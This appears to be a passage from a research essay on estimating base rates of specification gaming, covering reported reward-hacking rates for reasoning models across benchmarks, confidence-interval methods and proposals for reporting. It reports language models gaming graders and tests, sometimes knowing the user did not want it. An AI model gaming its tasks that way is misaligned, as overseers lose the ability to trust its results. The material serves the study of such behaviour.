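| *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* | Planted, often with no honest way to score well | One attempt, or a difference between two rates | A separate test for each setting | 32% to 170% relative rise after reasoning training |
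| Thaman | Shortcuts left in place | One step or one chain | Software rules, with a sample checked by hand | 0% to 13.9% by model |
| Zheng and colleagues | Natural and elicited | One selected trajectory | Three annotators | 69% |
| METR, HCAST | Natural | One run | A language model, then people | 0.7% |
| METR, RE-Bench | Natural | One run | People, starting from high scores | At least 30% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Natural | One task | Whether frontier models could hack it | 16% |

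A single rate is a poor guide to a model's general tendency to game, as the models that appear in more than one row show. The rate for o3 was 0.7% on HCAST, 11.8% in Thaman's benchmark, 16.0% in the text games and at least 30% on RE-Bench, although METR tested an earlier version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked in 9.5% of text-game trajectories but gamed 69.4% of the machine-learning tasks, while Kimi K2.5 had rates of 19.0% and 20.8%. Kimi's rate was therefore twice Claude's in the text games but less than a third of Claude's on the machine-learning tasks.

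### From a planted loophole to a base rate

A study with planted loopholes measures how often an agent uses a loophole when one is available. A base rate also depends on how often one is available. If an agent can game a task only when it contains a usable loophole, then:

**gaming rate = share of tasks with a usable loophole × chance that the agent uses it**

Researchers who plant a loophole in every task set the first factor, the share of tasks with a loophole, to 100%. If that share were instead 16%, as Zhong and colleagues found, an agent that exploited the loophole in 57.1% of those tasks would game about 9% of all tasks, and one that exploited it in 17.2% would game about 3%.

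Neither result is an estimate for real work. Researchers plant loopholes where an agent is likely to find them, whereas an agent may never notice a natural one. The 16% also applies to benchmark tasks, which are scored automatically, and much ordinary work is not. METR's rates avoid this problem because they combine both factors, but only for the tasks in METR's suites.

### Why the rates do not carry over to classical reinforcement learning

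A language model starts a task with extensive knowledge of files, tests and graders, which the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners lacked. METR makes the same comparison and adds that o3 often recognised that its behaviour was not what the user wanted.

The units also differ. A classical rate per training run covers many separately trained policies, whereas a thousand attempts by o3 all come from one trained model. Those attempts can show precisely how that model behaves, but not how often the same training with a different random seed would produce a model that games. Thaman's 13 models are only 13 results of training, however many tasks each one attempted.

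Most of these studies also test models after training has finished. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so any gaming there is behaviour learned in earlier training. A classical agent games the reward it trains on, often over millions of steps. It may find an exploit that a language model would miss in a few attempts, but it may also never find one that a language model would recognise immediately. The classical rate could therefore be higher or lower than any figure in the table.

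## Calculating a range and reporting it

A measured rate comes from a limited number of cases, so a second sample of the same size would probably give a different figure. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation between samples, so missed cases and unrepresentative samples need separate treatment.

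### Nine of 67 and nine of nine

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 learned humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, turns the nine of 67 into a range. Let r be the observed share, n the number of cases, and z the constant 1.96, which sets the confidence level at 95%. The limits are:

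**(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

With r = 0.134 and n = 67, the numerator is 0.163 ± 0.087 and the denominator is 1.057, so the interval runs from about 7% to 24%.

The simpler textbook formula, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), gives 5% to 22%, which is close enough. But for nine of nine it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that nine cases leave no uncertainty. An exact calculation avoids this. If the true share is q, the chance of getting nine of nine is q⁹. The usual two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower limit is the q for which q⁹ = 0.025, or about 66%.

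The 7% to 24% range is the share of all policies that both score highly and look unnatural, while the 66% to 100% range is the share of high-scoring policies that look unnatural. A designer deciding whether to trust a high score on this benchmark needs the second range, and someone estimating how much gaming a search produces needs something closer to the first. Neither range is a base rate, because the clips were not a random sample.

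The rate also depends on whether human raters or the reward function determines what counts as a high score. Across the study's benchmarks, human raters gave 75 clips a high completion rating, and 11 of those (15%) got a very low rating for naturalness. The Wilson interval is about 8% to 24%, far below the 66% lower limit for policies that scored highly on the humanoid reward.

### When nobody finds a case

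A count of zero also has a range. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no gaming in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For all but the smallest samples, this is very close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Cases without gaming | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
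| 19 | 15.8% | 14.6% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is that the true rate lies above the limit. A two-sided 95% interval for none in 19 would reach about 18%.

The audit of driving research found no blatant loopholes in 19 publications, so the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. That limit holds only if the publications were a random sample and every case would have been visible, and the audit met neither condition. If Knox and colleagues could detect only half of the cases, the limit would rise to about 29%.

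### Runs that share a reward function

The formulas so far treat each case as independent, but training runs under the same reward function are not, because a loophole that one agent finds is available to all the others. Five runs that game the same reward function are therefore weaker evidence about reward functions in general than five runs that each game a different one.

A researcher can account for this by resampling reward functions instead of runs. In the earlier hypothetical example, a group wrote 20 reward functions, trained five agents on each and found gaming in 12 of the 100 runs.

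1. Draw 20 reward functions at random from the 20, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all five runs for each function drawn, and calculate the share with gaming.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

| How the 12 gaming runs are spread | What the researcher resamples | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern | Runs | 6% to 19% |
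| Two under each of six functions | Reward functions | 4% to 20% |
| Four under each of three functions | Reward functions | 0% to 24% |

The range widens as gaming is concentrated in fewer functions. The 0% in the last row can't be right, since the group did find gaming. It appears because about one resample in 26 leaves out all three functions that led to gaming. Resampling is unreliable when so few functions account for all the cases, so the group would need to write more reward functions to get a reliable range.

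As a rough planning formula, n runs with m under each function are worth about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. The correlation ρ is 0 if runs under the same function are no more alike than other runs, and 1 if they always turn out the same way. With ρ at 0.5, 100 runs are worth about 33 independent runs if divided among 20 functions, and about 67 if divided among 50. A team that can do 100 runs and wants a rate for reward functions in general will therefore get a better estimate by writing more functions and using fewer seeds for each.

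Reward functions that share an environment have the same problem. To put intervals on the agreement between human ratings and benchmark scores, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* resampled whole tasks 2,000 times, because clips from one task share an environment, a measure of success and often a search. The researchers couldn't do this for the humanoid clips, which came from only two tasks, walking and crawling, so they resampled individual clips and warned that the resulting correlation interval was "correspondingly optimistic". The interval of 7% to 24% for nine of 67 is too narrow for the same reason.

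### Runs that nobody inspected

Suppose a team trains 100 agents, inspects 40 of the runs and finds gaming in six. The rate across all 100 runs is then between 6%, if none of the other 60 involved gaming, and 66%, if all of them did. Narrowing this range with the same data requires further assumptions.

| Assumption about the 60 uninspected runs | Gaming among them | Rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
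| None involved gaming | 0 | 6% |
| Gaming was as common as in the inspected runs | 9 | 15% |
| Gaming was twice as common | 18 | 24% |
| All involved gaming | 60 | 66% |

The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates always equals the share of runs that nobody inspected, here 60 percentage points. Training more agents does not narrow this gap unless somebody inspects their runs.

A team can narrow the range with an assumption it can defend. If it inspected its most suspicious runs first, it might argue that gaming was no more common in the runs it didn't inspect, which would put the rate between 6% and 15%. This assumption is reasonable if gaming makes a run look suspicious, but dull exploits often don't.

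Choosing the 40 runs at random is better, because the inspected runs then differ from the rest only by chance. The best estimate is 15%, and the Wilson interval for six of 40 is about 7% to 29%. All of these figures assume that the inspectors made no mistakes. If they did, the result for the inspected runs must be corrected for sensitivity and specificity before it is extended to the others.

### What a team should record

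Most of these calculations are easy, but few teams keep the numbers that go into them. A team that wants its work to contribute to a base rate should record:

- **Every version of the reward function**, including the discarded ones, with the number of agents trained on each.
- **The reason for each change.** A few fixed categories would do, such as gaming, slow learning, a programming error or simply trying different numbers. Without them, nobody can tell how many revisions removed gaming.
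- **Which runs somebody inspected and which nobody did**, and how the team chose. "At random" and "because the score looked odd" lead to very different estimates.
- **The detection method.** This includes the definition of gaming, the true objective and baseline, the number of episodes watched per policy, and any measured error rates.
- **Null results**, meaning inspected runs without gaming and reward functions that never led to it. They make up most of the denominator, and they are the easiest to leave out because nothing happened.

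The published summary can be short. If the invented group's 12 gaming runs were spread evenly over six functions, the group might report, "We did five runs with each of 20 reward functions and inspected them all. Gaming occurred under six of the functions, in 12% of runs (12 of 100; 95% range 4% to 20%, resampled by reward function)." Readers can also calculate a rate per reward function from this summary.

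### Proposals for fuller documentation

Several researchers have proposed documents that would include some of this. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) recommended in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, that designers of reinforcement learning systems keep a "Reward Report" and update it as the system changes. The researchers wanted it to become part of outside oversight in safety-critical fields, and hoped that regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups would use it.

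*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provides a template with six sections. A completed report explains how the designers built the reward function and chose the scale of each term, and states which events should trigger a review. It also lists known cases of "reward hacking" in the same field and explains how the current system avoids them. A changelog records each update and the reason for it.

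The changelog comes close to providing the data for a base rate, but it covers lessons from a deployed system. A designer could fill in the whole template without mentioning a dozen drafts that agents gamed before deployment. The template also leaves out how many agents the team trained and how many runs anyone inspected.

Knox and colleagues give simpler advice: a research paper should state the full problem specification and explain why the researchers chose it. They suggest that writing it down may itself reveal mistakes. They also recommend defining any shaping reward separately and reporting the return with and without it. Readers could then see whether an agent was collecting the shaping reward at the expense of the true one. These practices would make flaws in published reward functions easier to find, but would not show what happened to earlier versions.

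*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) contains the proposal that comes closest to covering discarded work. It describes an "evidence card" that lists every component of the reward, reports how sensitive the results are to the weights, and documents the policies that the team rejected during development. Zhao argues that the field learns little when failed attempts stay unpublished. However, the card does not include a count of inspected runs. Most reinforcement learning research in healthcare also trains policies on past patient records, because experimenting on patients would be unsafe, so there may be no rollouts in which to look for gaming.

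### Whether anyone has adopted them

Reward Reports do not seem to have become routine. Gilbert and colleagues published four examples, covering Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. They wrote the BlenderBot report in correspondence with the chatbot's designers. On the Reward Reports home page, the organisers advertise for interns to help expand the collection, but they name no organisation that has adopted the format.

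The idea has spread further in teaching and in other papers. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) presents Reward Reports as an example of documentation that follows a system after deployment. In *Deep RL Course documentation*, Lambert teaches them to students of the AI company Hugging Face. He writes that many of the most influential systems belong to largely unregulated private companies, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public". But outsiders can't document drafts and training runs they never saw. Companies may keep similar records internally, but nobody else could use those to calculate a rate.

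It is harder to tell whether researchers have followed the advice to publish full specifications. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten of the 19 publications in the driving audit, and only one gave a full specification. Repeating the audit on current papers would show whether that has changed. A recent check of a different item, repeated training runs, is not encouraging. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) examined the full text of 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found evidence of repeated runs in ten (24%). Readers of the other 32 cannot tell whether a second run would have behaved the same way. Zhao's evidence card dates from September 2026, so it is too early to judge whether researchers have adopted it.

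### Objections to fuller reporting

The most obvious objection is the extra work. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of the field, reports that documentation checklists meet "severe reluctance", partly because gathering the information is tedious and partly because people doubt that the checklists work. That doubt is reasonable when a form asks for paragraphs of reflection that nobody reads. Most of the items a base rate needs are counts, though, and software can save each reward function and run automatically. People still have to inspect clips, but a random sample keeps this manageable. Inspecting 100 clips at two minutes each would take a little over three hours.

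Extra training runs are more expensive. *From Reasoning to Agentic* suggests that computing costs may partly explain why repeated training was rarer in some kinds of paper than in others. But a team can contribute to a base rate without extra runs by reporting the ones it carried out anyway, even if there was only one per reward function.

Page limits are a weaker objection, because the full record can go in an appendix or a data file. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows that this is practical. Its appendix lists all 24 configurations the researchers tried while developing a new search method, with the change tested and the number of seeds for each. Eight of the 24 did worse on average than the original method. The table covers versions of a search method rather than a reward function, but a log of reward functions would look much the same.

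The lack of credit is harder to fix. A researcher who reports that agents gamed a third of the drafts may look careless beside a rival who never checked. Zhao hopes standard cards would reward useful negative findings, but that would work only if reviewers and employers valued the cards. Requiring the same few counts from every paper would at least remove the disadvantage of being honest. Lehman and colleagues offered co-authorship for anecdotes and received 90 submissions, so a similar offer for complete development logs might work too.

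Companies have another reason to hold back. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* argues that releasing the reward models used to train chatbots would create risk and complexity for developers that outweigh the benefit to the few researchers able to study them. The same concern could apply to a reward function that controls a commercial robot. A company could publish the counts and its definition of gaming while keeping the reward function secret. Outsiders would then have a rate but would have to trust the company's judgment about which runs to count.
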